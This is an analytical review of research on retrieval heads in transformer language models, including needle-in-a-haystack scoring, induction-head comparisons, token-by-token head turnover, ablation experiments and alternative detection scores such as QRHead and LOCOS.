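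$$R_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} s_{h,t} \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_h = \frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{t : s_{h,t} > 0\}\big|$$

The first head's activation frequency is 0.5 and the second's is 1. A head's retrieval score $R_h$ can never exceed its activation frequency $F_h$, and $R_h/F_h$ is the average share of the needle that the head copies when it copies anything.

In Llama-2-7B-80K, 12 heads had an activation frequency of 1, meaning they copied something in every test. Yi-6B-200K had 36 such heads. The other retrieval heads were active only on certain tokens and in certain contexts. With the San Francisco needle, some heads were active across the whole sentence, while others were active only on "eating a sandwich" or only on "in Dolores park".

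The paper that introduced the fixed-set account therefore reports a fixed core with a changing group of heads around it. Even a core head described as "always active" may copy only one word of each needle, because that is enough to give it an activation frequency of 1, the same as a head that copies every word. Both measures summarise a whole answer, so neither shows which heads copy at a given token, which is what Lin's team set out to track.

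Wu and colleagues treat a large gap between a head's activation frequency and its retrieval score as a sign of context sensitivity. This works for a head that copies only part of each needle. But a head that copies the whole needle in half of the tests and nothing in the rest has no gap, even though the context switches it on and off completely. A low activation frequency is better evidence of this on-off dependence than a large gap.

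### Why partial masking gives partial answers

Llama-2-7B-80K still scored 63.6 on the needle test with its top 20 heads by retrieval score masked. Those 20 should include most or all of the 12 always-active heads, which are among the model's strongest. The heads that are active only in some contexts must therefore be able to do much of the retrieval, at least when the stronger ones are masked.

Masking retrieval heads also degrades answers piece by piece. If one strong head copies the whole needle and two weaker heads copy "sit in Dolores Park" and "at noon", masking the strong head leaves no head to copy the part about the sandwich, and the model produces a fluent answer from the remaining pieces. Wu and colleagues saw such answers after masking the heads with scores above 0.4. As they masked more heads, invented answers became more common, until retrieval failed completely. In the 2024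 version, they describe the heads as compensating for one another and say each holds a small piece of the needle.

Partial answers could also have a simpler explanation. All the heads might carry the whole needle with different strengths, so masking some of them would weaken the signal for every word, and the words that are hardest to guess would disappear first. Some heads attend to particular phrases even when nothing is masked, which favours the view that different heads carry different pieces. The two explanations are compatible, and masking heads in order of their scores can't distinguish between them. Masking only the heads that respond to "in Dolores park" would be a better test. If those heads carry only that phrase, the answer should lose the park but keep the sandwich.

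### Are retrieval heads induction heads under another name?

The copy-based score makes it hard to distinguish retrieval heads from induction heads. Once the model has written "eat", an induction head can find "eat" in the needle and copy the next word, "a", then find "a" and copy "sandwich", and so on. It would have to match several preceding words to tell this "a" from the thousands of others in the haystack. An ideal head of this kind would miss only the first word of the ten-word needle, because the model hasn't yet written anything to match. It would score 0.9 and rank among the strongest retrieval heads.

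The model has to search for the first word, but the score gives that word no extra weight. A head that used the question to find the needle and copied only "eat", leaving the rest to induction heads, would score 0.1, just short of the threshold. A list of retrieval heads could therefore leave out the head that starts the copy and consist mostly of heads that continue it.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval heads are closely connected to induction heads but deny that they rediscovered them. They say the 2022 work on induction heads used smaller models and studied in-context learning, not questions about long documents. The first point is only partly right, since that work included models with up to 13 billion parameters, and neither point settles whether the heads are the same. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* distinguishes the two by function. An induction head responds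 to a repeated token, while a retrieval head copies a distant passage because the question requires it. On this view, some heads could perform both functions.

In *RazorAttention*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead defined retrieval heads by their attention to repeated random tokens. They took the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and added the top 1% of "echo heads", which attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token rather than the token after it. They then limited every other head to the most recent 4,000 tokens and tested the model on questions about documents. The model scored 45.5, compared with 46.9 when all heads could read the full text and 40.7 when randomly chosen heads could read it instead. Heads chosen without any question or needle therefore preserved most of the benefit of a long context. However, they made up 15% of all heads, far more than the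 3% to 6% that pass the copying test.

### What retrieval heads match

The most direct measurements come from *HeadMem*, in which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a model's own heads to search long documents. They scored each head by how much attention the words of a question put on the answer in the text, rather than by the copy-based score, and kept the 16 highest-scoring heads in each model. The heads process each question alone and compare it with keys stored earlier, so the question never passes through the model together with the document.

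In the first test, the models read 200 random tokens followed by a repeat of the same tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the detected heads had an average induction score of 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the other heads. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the induction score and the detection score was 0.70 in Llama, 0.45 in Mistral-7B and 0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Next they looked at words from the question that also occur in the document. Take the question "How long is the notice period?" and a contract that contains the words "notice period". At the question's "notice", an induction head should attend to the contract's "period", the word after the match. A duplicate-token head, like an echo head, should attend to the contract's "notice" itself. Ma and colleagues measured how much of a question word's attention went to each kind of position:

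| Model | Where the detected heads look | Detected heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Just after the matching word | 8.99% | 0.38% |
| Mistral-7B | Just after the matching word | 3.78% | 0.19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | At the matching word | 7.01% | 0.31% |

A head that spread its attention evenly would put about 0.05% of it there. Llama's and Mistral's detected heads therefore behave like induction heads as a group, but Qwen2.5's do not. Their average induction score on the random tokens was 0.009, compared with 0.039 for the model's other heads. The vector at "notice" can't contain anything about the words that follow it, so a head that attends to it has located the passage but can't read the answer from it, and some other head must do that.

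The match with induction heads therefore holds in only some models. Even in Llama, where the correlation is 0.70, many heads rank high on one measure but not the other. All three models share a looser algorithm, in which they look up the question's words in the document.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the models need these heads when they read the question and document together as usual. On texts of 32,000 tokens, masking Llama's 16 detected heads lowered its score from 82.5 to 54.4. When they instead masked random sets of 16 heads from the same layers, the median score across 23 sets was 79.3. In Qwen2.5, masking the detected heads lowered the score from 71.5 to 44.1, compared with a median of 64.2 for random sets.

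Three of the random sets in Llama did at least as much damage as the detected heads. The five sets that contained at least one of two particular heads in layer 8 were the five most harmful, and neither head was on the list of 16. Masking one of these two on its own lowered the score by 17 points. It may supply information that the retrieval heads need, as a previous-token head does for an induction head, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Either way, a head can be very important for retrieval without attending to the answer, and a list based on that attention will omit it.

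### Evidence that shares no words with the question

The heads that Ma and colleagues identified look up the question's words, but they also match related meanings to some extent, though much less reliably in longer texts. Ma and colleagues describe passages that share no words with the question as a limit of their heads, yet the heads found some of these passages in NoLiMa, the needle test without shared wording. The system selects 2,048 tokens for the model to reread, and this selection contained the needle in 73% of cases at 8,000 tokens, 36% at 32,000 and 8% at 128,000. A random selection of the same size would cover about 26%, 6% and 2% of the text. A standard keyword search found the needle in only 16% of cases at 8,000 tokens and almost never at the longer lengths. Llama's top two heads, both in layer 2, found only 37% of the needles at 8,000 tokens on their own, so the heads in later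 layers, where the vectors carry more context, evidently contribute a lot.

Chains of evidence are harder to retrieve. In a variable-tracking test, the text might contain "A = 50417", "B = A" and "C = B" far apart, and the question asks which variables equal 50417. Only the first statement contains that number, so the number doesn't lead to the others. The system never selected all five statements of a chain. When Ma and colleagues added the missing statements by hand, Llama's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 35.8 to 98.8, so the model could follow the chain once it had all the statements.

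Part of this failure comes from the model reading the question without the document. When it processed the two together, selections based on 16 heads chosen for that setting contained 80% to 83% of the variables, compared with 41% to 51% when it read the question separately. In a normal run, the position that has read "A = 50417" can pass "A" to heads in later layers, which can then search for it.

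## Do the retrieving heads change from one token to the next?

Lin and colleagues scored every head at every generated token, rather than over whole answers as Wu and colleagues did, in five open models with roughly 3 to 13 billion parameters. They report that the active heads change considerably from one token to the next, and conclude that a fixed list of heads cannot replace the ones active at each step. Their evidence for the change is good, but their evidence against a fixed list is much weaker, because their own averages imply that about 100 heads in each model account for roughly 90% or more of the activity.

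### Scoring one step at a time

For head $h$ at generation step $t$, let $i^*$ be the position that gets the most attention. The score is

$$S(h,t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i^*\in N \text{ and } x_{i^*}=\hat y_t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the set of positions in the needle, $x_{i^*}$ is the token at position $i^*$ and $\hat y_t$ is the token the model generates. This is the copying test from 2024, but Lin and colleagues no longer divide by the length of the needle, because they want a result for each token and not for each answer.

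They also changed the needle, because most of the models are newer than Kamradt's test and may have seen the sandwich sentence in training. The new needle is "The magic word is" followed by a UUID, a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits and four hyphens, and the question is "What is the magic word?" Every run uses a new identifier. For example, an identifier might contain "b41d", which the model processes as the tokens "b", "41" and "d". A head that attends most to the needle's "41" while the model generates "41" scores 1. If it still attends most to "41" while the model generates "d", it scores 0.

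As in the original test, only the position with the most attention counts, so a tiny shift in attention can switch a head from active to inactive. Some of the measured change may therefore come from heads near this cut-off.

The way a model copies whole words can have a similar effect. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes "concept" induction heads, which attend to the end of a multi-token word instead of the next token. If "Dolores" is split into "Dol" and "ores", such a head might attend to "ores" while the model writes both tokens. It would score 0 on "Dol" and 1 on "ores", even though its behavior stayed the same. This can't explain much of the change with a random identifier, which contains no words, but it would matter for a needle in ordinary English.

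### How much the active set changes

Lin and colleagues compare sets of heads by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no heads in common.

| Model | Active heads per step (mean ± standard deviation) | Heads active at least once | Jaccard similarity with the top 20 static heads | Jaccard similarity between consecutive steps |
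|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.97 ± 7.69 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.69 ± 6.18 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 ± 10.43 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.20 ± 5.49 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 ± 7.09 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, only about 1% of heads are active at a typical step, but 23% are active at some point. If every step had 13 active heads, a similarity of 0.28 would mean that consecutive steps share between five and six. In Llama-2-13B and Phi-4-mini, about two thirds of the active heads would stay active from one step to the next.

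The number of active heads varies a lot, though, and this lowers the similarity even when no head replaces another. Suppose 20 heads are active at one step and only six of them are active at the next. The similarity is 0.30, close to the average for Llama-3.1-8B, although no new head has become active. Low similarity between consecutive steps can therefore reflect heads replacing one another, the same group growing and shrinking, or both. Counting the newly active heads at each step would separate the two effects.

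These results don't contradict the finding that 12 heads in Llama-2-7B-80K are always active, because a head counts as always active even if it copies only one token per answer.

### Do the active heads rotate within a larger pool?

Lin and colleagues tested whether a list of 20 static heads was too short by extending it to 50 and then 100 heads. The similarity between the list and the active heads fell in every model, for example from 0.35 to 0.21 and then 0.12 in Llama-3.1-8B. They took this as confirmation that the active heads are "not merely a rotation within a slightly larger fixed pool".

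But the similarity has to be low when one set has 100 heads and the other has about 13. Even if every active head in Llama-3.1-8B always belonged to the top 100, the average similarity would be only 12.97/100, or 0.130, compared with the actual figure of 0.124.

The published averages also give a minimum for how many active heads are on the list. Lin and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it needs only one step. Write $A_t$ for the set of active heads at step $t$ and $K$ for a static list of $k$ heads. The two sets together contain at least $k$ heads, so

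$$J_t=\frac{|A_t\cap K|}{|A_t\cup K|}\le\frac{|A_t\cap K|}{k}\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \overline{|A_t\cap K|}\;\ge\; k\,\overline{J}$$

where the bars denote averages over steps. For Llama-3.1-8B and a list of 100, the average number of shared heads is at least 100 × 0.1236, or 12.36. That is 95% of the 12.97 heads active at an average step. The same calculation for the other lists and models gives these minimum shares of the active heads:

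| Model | In the top 20 | In the top 50 | In the top 100 | 100 heads as a share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 81% | 95% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65% | 91% | 99% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 75% | 89% | 9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 67% | 90% | 99% | 6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 60% | 89% | 99% | 13% |

The calculation assumes that the average similarity and the average number of active heads cover the same steps. If the similarity left out steps with no active heads while the head count included them, the true shares could be lower. Such a mismatch could also have pushed the calculated minimum above the average number of active heads, which is impossible. The minimum stays just below that average in all five models, which is only weak evidence against a mismatch.

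If the assumption holds, the active heads rotate within a pool of about 100. Many other heads are active at least once, but only rarely. Llama-3.1-8B has at least 138 such heads outside its top 100, and together they account for at most 0.61 of the 12.97 heads active at an average step. On average, each is active in fewer than one step in 200. A rare head could still be essential at the step where it is active, as Lin and colleagues argue, but counting active heads can't establish that.

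A pool of 100 heads is five times the size of the lists of 20 that Lin and colleagues used for comparison. It is also larger than the 31 to 61 retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues' percentages imply for a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. But 50 heads, a number within that range, cover at least 81% of the activity in this model. The pool may also be specific to this test. All the needles follow one sentence pattern, so the calculation isn't evidence that the same 100 heads would retrieve a notice period from a contract.

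Lin and colleagues also argue for a broad set of heads from the entropy $-\sum_h p_h \ln p_h$, where $p_h$ is the probability that head $h$ is active. They compare their values, which range from 3.0 to 4.9, with $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, the value for 20 equally used heads. This comparison works only if the probabilities sum to one. Because several heads are active at once, they sum to the average number of active heads instead. With $p_h$ defined this way, 20 heads that were active at every step would have an entropy of zero.

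If $p_h$ is instead each head's share of all activity, 3.82 for Llama-3.1-8B corresponds to about 45 equally used heads, which fits within a pool of 100. But 4.90 for Llama-2-13B would correspond to 134 heads, which is incompatible with the table above. If 100 heads account for 99% of the activity and the other 72 for the rest, the entropy can't exceed about 4.7. The entropy values are therefore poor evidence about the size of the pool.

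### Masking the heads active at each step

To test whether the model needs the active heads, Lin and colleagues had it generate each token twice. The model first generated the token normally so that they could identify the active heads. They then discarded the token and had the model generate it again with those heads masked. For comparison, they masked either top-ranked static heads or random heads, in both cases as many as were active on average. They did five runs for each combination of haystack length and needle depth.

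In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the active heads made the model fail at nearly every length and depth. Masking the same average number of static or random heads made it fail at only some lengths and depths. This is strong evidence that the model usually needs at least some of the heads that are attending to the right token. The evidence that static heads matter less is weaker, for several reasons.

The two methods mask the same number of heads only on average. The first method removes every active head at every step, whether there are five or 25, while the static mask always removes about 13. At a step with 13 active heads and a similarity of 0.35 to the top 20, eight or nine active heads would be on the static list. Masking all 20 would leave four or five active heads unmasked, and masking 13 would leave at least as many. The experiment therefore compares removing all the active heads with removing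 only some of them. Masking the top 50 or top 100 static heads, and comparing the results with random sets of the same size, would be a fairer test of a fixed pool. On a harder needle test, Gema and colleagues abolished retrieval in Qwen3-8B by ablating a fixed set of 50 heads chosen with a different score.

The scoring also exaggerates differences between the masks. An answer counts as correct only if it contains the whole identifier, so an answer with one wrong character scores the same as no answer. If an identifier takes 25 tokens, a model that gets each token right 99% of the time reproduces the whole string in 78% of runs, while one that gets each right 90% of the time does so in only 7%. *RAT* (2025), which presents an architecture combining attention with a recurrent network, attributes weak results on UUID needles partly to exact-match scoring. This scoring can't explain why masking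 active heads did the most damage, since the same rule applied to every mask, but it can turn a modest difference per token into a large one per answer. Lin and colleagues also scored answers with ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit.

There is also a circularity in how the experimenters select the active heads. A first run shows them which token the model will generate, and they then mask the heads that attend most to that token. They choose the static heads without this information. The result is still informative, because masking the active heads could have had no effect if other heads carried the same information. But a list chosen with knowledge of the answer has an advantage over one chosen without it, even if the same pool of heads does all the retrieving.

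Gema and colleagues select heads by how much they raise the logit of the correct answer. They recognised a related risk, that ablating such heads might damage the answer even if the heads retrieve nothing. As a control, they ablated heads that raised this logit mainly from text outside the needle, and the model's scores stayed close to those after random ablation. A similar control for the step-by-step experiment would mask heads that attend most to the wrong part of the needle.

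### When static heads step in

Lin and colleagues then masked active heads in Llama-3.1-8B, in increments of five, to see whether static heads would take over. They ran 20 tests at each increment with a 5,000-token haystack. Accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time they had masked 20 heads. Once they masked five or more, between 4.5 and 7 of the top 20 static heads became newly active. They conclude that static heads partly compensate but cannot replace the active ones.

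The masking also removes many static heads, because the two groups overlap. Masking all 13 heads active at a typical step would leave only 11 or 12 of the top 20 static heads. The experiment tests whether those remaining static heads can replace all the masked heads, including the static ones.

The measure of compensation is also generous. Under heavy masking, later steps often had no active heads, so Lin and colleagues counted the largest number of newly active static heads at any single step of an answer. If six static heads became active at one step and none did afterwards, the answer would count as having six, even though a correct answer requires the right token at every step.

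A newly active head also isn't necessarily helping the damaged model. It counts as compensating if it attends most to the needle token that the model generates, even if that token is wrong. For example, if the next token should be "41" but the model writes "d", a head that attends most to the needle's "d" would count, although it may have contributed to the mistake.

Partial compensation is common after ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer and found that another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual heads in a one-billion-parameter model across a million tokens of ordinary text, and found that the repair was incomplete. Removing important heads from a completely fixed mechanism could therefore produce the same pattern, in which other heads compensate but performance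 still falls.

### Questions that combine several facts

The copying test doesn't suit answers that the model has to work out. For example, a question might ask where the director of a certain film was born, with one passage naming the director and another giving the birthplace. While the model uses the first passage, it may not copy anything from it. Lin and colleagues therefore used a different score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts:

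$$S'(h,t)=\frac{\text{attention to the supporting facts}}{\text{attention to all text except the first tokens and the most recent ones}}$$

They excluded the first tokens, which attract attention even when they are irrelevant, and the most recent ones, because attention to them is not long-range retrieval. If a head puts 0.15 of its attention on the supporting facts, 0.05 on other passages and 0.80 on the excluded tokens, it scores 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. A head counts as active if its score exceeds a set threshold.

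Different heads were again active at different steps. Masking the active heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced answer quality far more than masking the same number of static or random heads. This supports the earlier result and avoids the circularity described above, because the score does not depend on the token the model generates. The problem of comparing a complete set of active heads with an incomplete one remains.

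However, the new score can be the same for a mostly idle head as for one that attends heavily to the evidence. A head with 0.03 of its attention on the supporting facts and 0.01 on other passages also scores 0.75, although it puts 96% of its attention on excluded tokens. Some of the fluctuation on HotpotQA may come from small changes in how idle heads divide their remaining attention between the supporting facts and other passages.

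### Can the model's state predict the active heads?

Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that the model prepares its retrieval in advance. They compared the final hidden state (the residual stream after the last layer) with the scores of all heads at the same step and up to ten steps later. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the hidden state's entries and the weighted sum of the head scores that correlate most strongly with each other. The highest correlation was 0.966 at the same step, 0.931 one step later and 0.915 two steps later. They interpret this as evidence of "an internal planning mechanism".

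The result for the same step can't be evidence of planning, because the model computes the final hidden state after all its heads have run. The state also determines which token the model generates, and a head counts as active only if it attends to that token. A strong correlation is therefore partly built into the definition.

The correlations with later steps are more interesting because the state comes before the heads it predicts. But the answers are UUIDs, which always have eight digits, a hyphen, four digits, another hyphen and so on. If some heads tend to be active at the start of an identifier and others just after a hyphen, a state that encodes only the position in the answer would predict them. Predicting the active heads from position alone would show how much of the correlation this explains. The highest correlation also describes only the single best combination of head scores,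 so it can be very high even if most heads are hard to predict. A similar correlation on HotpotQA, where answers are less uniform, makes position a less complete explanation but doesn't establish that the state contains a plan.

They also trained a small neural network, or probe, for each model to predict which heads were active from the hidden state at the same step. For Llama-3.1-8B, 83% of the heads that the probe picked were active, and it picked 84% of the active heads. The F1 score, which combines those two rates, ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the five models. Predicting the same 20 static heads at every step would give an F1 of only about 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, based on their similarity of 0.35 to the active heads. The hidden state therefore contains a lot of information about the current step that the static list lacks.

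On HotpotQA, similar probes predicted the heads' numerical scores, explaining 72% to 81% of the variance. Lin and colleagues put the probes to practical use in a question-answering trial, choosing heads step by step. The results show that the active set is predictable, which is compatible with a stable group of heads that respond to particular conditions.

### Heads that rest between uses

A head can have a fixed function without always being active. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes heads that copy information on certain trigger tokens. On other tokens, they attend to an attention sink, a position that adds almost nothing to the residual stream and is often the first token. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) demonstrates this with a single head trained on a task that requires an output for some inputs and almost none for others. The head learned to use the sink for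 inputs that required almost no output. If retrieval heads work this way, the set of active heads could change at every token while each head's function stayed the same.

How much a head's attention shifts may be a stable property of that head. *FlexiCache* (2025) measured whether heads kept attending most to the same blocks of text over successive steps. Some did, while others kept shifting, and the heads that shifted most were largely the same across tasks. This finding concerns where heads attend, not whether they copy the right token, but it suggests that the division of labour among heads can be stable even when some heads' attention varies.

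In *PeekKV*, a direct follow-up to the work of Lin and colleagues, Go and Park (2026) found that much of the change happens at particular points in the text. They scored each head by the largest attention weight it put on any single position in the prompt, excluding the first and most recent tokens. They then ranked the heads by this score over a whole answer and tested how well the scores from a single step predicted that ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.58 at the last token of the prompt and 0.77 one step later, at the first generated token.

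On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the correlation at the first generated token was only 0.41. Code often starts with formatting or syntax tokens, such as "import", "def" or punctuation, and about five of these came before the first content token, such as a function name. At that content token, the correlation rose to 0.77. Go and Park conclude that the active heads change mainly between reading the prompt and writing the answer, and on format tokens, but remain stable across content tokens.

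This could explain some of the change in the needle tests, where the identifier contains four hyphens and the model may introduce it with "The magic word is". It can't explain all of the change, because most tokens in the identifier carry content. Go and Park also used a different measure, which gives a head a high score for attending sharply to one position, whether or not that position holds the next token. Their correlation covers all heads, including those that never retrieve anything. The same group of heads could therefore attend sharply at every step while different members attended to the right token.

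Go and Park's results suggest that the important heads can be identified once for a whole answer, rather than at every token. They limited how much of the prompt's keys and values Llama-3.1-8B could keep in memory, and gave more space to groups of heads that were active at the first content token. With 10% of the usual memory, the model scored 89.9 on a set of long-context tasks, compared with 93.9 with full memory. When they took all their signals from the end of the prompt instead, the score dropped to 78.7, mostly because different heads got more memory. The other heads always kept a small amount of memory, so this isn't equivalent to masking them.

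### Lists that change but still work

The turnover Lin and colleagues found is a good reason not to use a list of 20 static heads to judge whether a model is retrieving at a given token. Some of those heads will be inactive at that token, and up to about half of the active heads may be missing from the list. Masking a larger fixed set of heads could still disrupt retrieval.

*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieving heads between context lengths, rather than from one token to the next, in models that process both text and images. For contexts of 8,000 and 128,000 tokens separately, the study selected the 5% of heads whose attention moved most towards the evidence when the prompt contained the real question instead of "N/A". On average across six models, the two lists shared 71% of their heads for text and 60% for images.

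Despite these differences, masking the heads on either list disabled retrieval at the other length in Qwen3-VL-8B, where 5% of heads is 58. Masking the heads found at 8,000 tokens reduced accuracy on contexts of more than 100,000 tokens to 9.1% for text and 0% for images. Masking the heads found at 128,000 tokens reduced both to 0% on contexts of 8,000 to 35,000 tokens. Masking 58 random heads reduced accuracy far less. The heads common to both lists may be responsible, which would fit a stable core of retrieval heads plus others that change.

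Li and colleagues also found that masking heads only while the model generated its answer did much less damage than also masking them while it read the prompt. Part of the retrieval therefore happens before the model writes its first token, so a score for each generated token can't detect it.

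## How much depends on the way a retrieval head is detected?

Most of the evidence that retrieving heads change from token to token comes from the copying test. Other tests pick out quite different heads in the same model. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* ranks the heads of Llama-3.1-8B once by copying and once by how strongly the words of a question attend to the relevant passage. The two rankings share only 8 of their top 32 heads and 32 of their top 64.

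Random lists of these lengths would share about one and four heads respectively, so the two scores measure something related. But sampling noise can't explain their disagreement, because the question-based score gave similar lists when the researchers applied it to three separate samples of 128 questions. Any two of the lists shared 51 to 53 of their top 64 heads.

Even similar scores can identify different heads as retrieval heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* compares two scores that measure attention to the needle, one from the position where the answer begins and the other from the answer's own tokens. The resulting lists of heads have a Jaccard similarity of 0.22 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.47 in OLMo-2-7B. If the two lists for each model are the same length, they share about 36% and 64% of their heads, respectively.

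Which heads count as retrieval heads also depends on the cut-off. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) counts a head as a retrieval head for one prompt if the correct answer is among the ten tokens its output promotes most. The head qualifies for a style of prompts if it passes on at least 10% of them, so it can qualify while failing on 90%.

### Attention from the question to the passage

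The question-based score is called QRHead. For a question $q$ and a set $D^*$ of positions in the relevant passages, head $h$ scores

$$\mathrm{QR}_h(q)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\;\sum_{j\in D^*}A^{h}_{ij}$$

If a question has four tokens, and they put 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0 of their attention on the relevant passage, the head's score is the average, 0.15. The score doesn't use the answer, so a head can score high even if the model then paraphrases the passage. It also measures attention while the model reads the question, whereas the copying score measures it while the model writes.

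The researchers used 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories, to choose heads. Masking the top 32 in Llama-3.1-8B made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though they had chosen those heads on the needle test.

QRHead also works as a search tool. For each passage, the retriever averages the scores of 16 heads (32 in a 70-billion-parameter model) and subtracts the score the passage gets when the question is just "N/A". The model is then given only the highest-ranked passages. With Llama-3.1-8B on LongMemEval, the top ten passages included 91.8% of the relevant ones, compared with 79.2% for the better of two conventional neural retrievers. Compared with giving it the full text, this improved the model's answers by more than 10% on both LongMemEval and CLIPPER, which tests claims about books.

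The retriever also re-ranked search results well on BEIR, a collection of search tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 49.7, compared with 48.5 for a similar method that uses every head and 46.3 for RankGPT, which prompts the model to sort the passages. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, RankGPT scored higher, 51.9 to 50.1, but needed more than 200 rounds of generation.

QRHead differs from the copying score in both its formula and its data, and the researchers tested the two changes separately. They chose 16 heads in each way and measured how well those heads' attention ranked passages:

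| How the heads were chosen | Llama-3.1-8B, BEIR | Llama-3.1-8B, LongMemEval | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying score, needle test | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| QRHead score, needle test | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| QRHead score, LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |

Changing only the score produced almost half of the total improvement for Llama on LongMemEval, and more than 70% in the other three columns. The copying score therefore misses useful heads even on the needle test, the task it was designed for.

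A QRHead list is also fairly stable. Heads chosen on texts of 32,000 tokens retrieved 85.2% of the relevant passages in LongMemEval at 128,000 tokens, compared with 85.6% for heads chosen at the longer length. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked a fixed set of heads while Qwen3-8B traced a path through a long list of links. The heads usually kept ranking the correct next link near the top, even when the model mostly chose wrongly.

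### Scoring what a head writes

Both scores above use only the attention weights, so they leave out the OV circuit. Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), a method from Gema, Alex and Minervini, includes it. The difference matters most for non-literal retrieval, where the model can't find the answer by matching words.

Suppose the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower". "What does Yuki live next to?" is a literal question, because it repeats the needle's wording and the model can copy the rest. "Which character lives in France?" is non-literal. A head might answer it by attending to "Tower" and writing "Yuki", since the vector at "Tower" can contain information about earlier words in the sentence. This head's copying score would be zero, because the model does not generate "Tower".

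Gema and colleagues report that the highest copying score of any head fell from 0.97 on the ordinary needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share no wording with the needle. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between the attended token and the answer. Answer length may also contribute, because NoLiMa answers have only two to five tokens. A score divided by needle length would therefore be low even for a head that copied the whole answer.

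LOCOS instead measures how much a head adds to the logit of the correct token $y$ through each position $j$:

$$\phi_{ij}=u_y\cdot\left(A_{ij}\,W_O W_V x_j\right)$$

Here $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for $y$, and the part in brackets is what the head writes at position $i$ after reading position $j$. In the paper's "Yuki" example, the head with an attention weight of 0.30 has a $\phi$ of about 0 because its output is at right angles to $u_y$. The head with a weight of 0.08 has a $\phi$ of about 1.3.

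A head might also favour "Yuki" wherever it reads from, for example because the name is common in the text. LOCOS corrects for this by comparing the needle with an average stretch of other text of the same length. If $N$ is the set of needle positions and $n$ is the number of positions in total, the score at one step is

$$\Phi_i=\sum_{j\in N}\phi_{ij}\;-\;\frac{|N|}{n-|N|}\sum_{j\notin N}\phi_{ij}$$

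Gema and colleagues illustrate this with a 12-token needle in a context of 3,000 tokens. If the needle adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total, an average 12-token stretch of the other text adds 0.23, so the head scores 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. The final score is the average of $\Phi_i$ over every step where the model generates a correct answer token, in tests that the model answered mostly correctly.

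The formula assumes that a head's output reaches the unembedding unchanged. If a head's output favours the answer only after a later MLP transforms it, LOCOS will miss that head.

### What the model loses without these heads

Gema and colleagues ablated heads by replacing each head's query with its average, so that where the head attended no longer depended on what the model was looking for. They tested the models on 800 NoLiMa prompts that they hadn't used to choose the heads. The measure is ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. These are the results for Qwen3-8B after ablating 50 heads, or about 4% of the total:

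| How the heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Copying score, NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Copying score, ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Attention-only version of LOCOS, NoLiMa | 0.148 |
| LOCOS, NoLiMa | 0.000 |

Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads in six models from three families brought ROUGE-L close to zero in five of them and to about 0.1 in Qwen3-32B. Ablating random heads left scores between 0.358 and 0.402.

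The attention-only version replaces $\phi_{ij}$ with the attention weight $A_{ij}$ and keeps the comparison between needle and other text. With heads chosen on NoLiMa, moving from the copying score to the attention-only version lowered ROUGE-L by 0.189, and adding the OV circuit lowered it by another 0.148. The OV circuit therefore accounts for only part of the improvement, and much of it comes from no longer requiring a literal match.

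Including the OV circuit in the detection score also helps more in some models than in others. Ablating the heads selected by LOCOS did more damage than ablating those selected by the attention-only version in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B, and about the same in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The result reversed in Gemma-3-27B, where ROUGE-L after 20 ablations was 0.369 with LOCOS and 0.118 with attention alone. Gema and colleagues tried correcting LOCOS for the effect of later layers with a learned linear map. This narrowed the gap when they ablated many heads, but removing the few top-ranked heads then did less damage, so the reversal remains unexplained.

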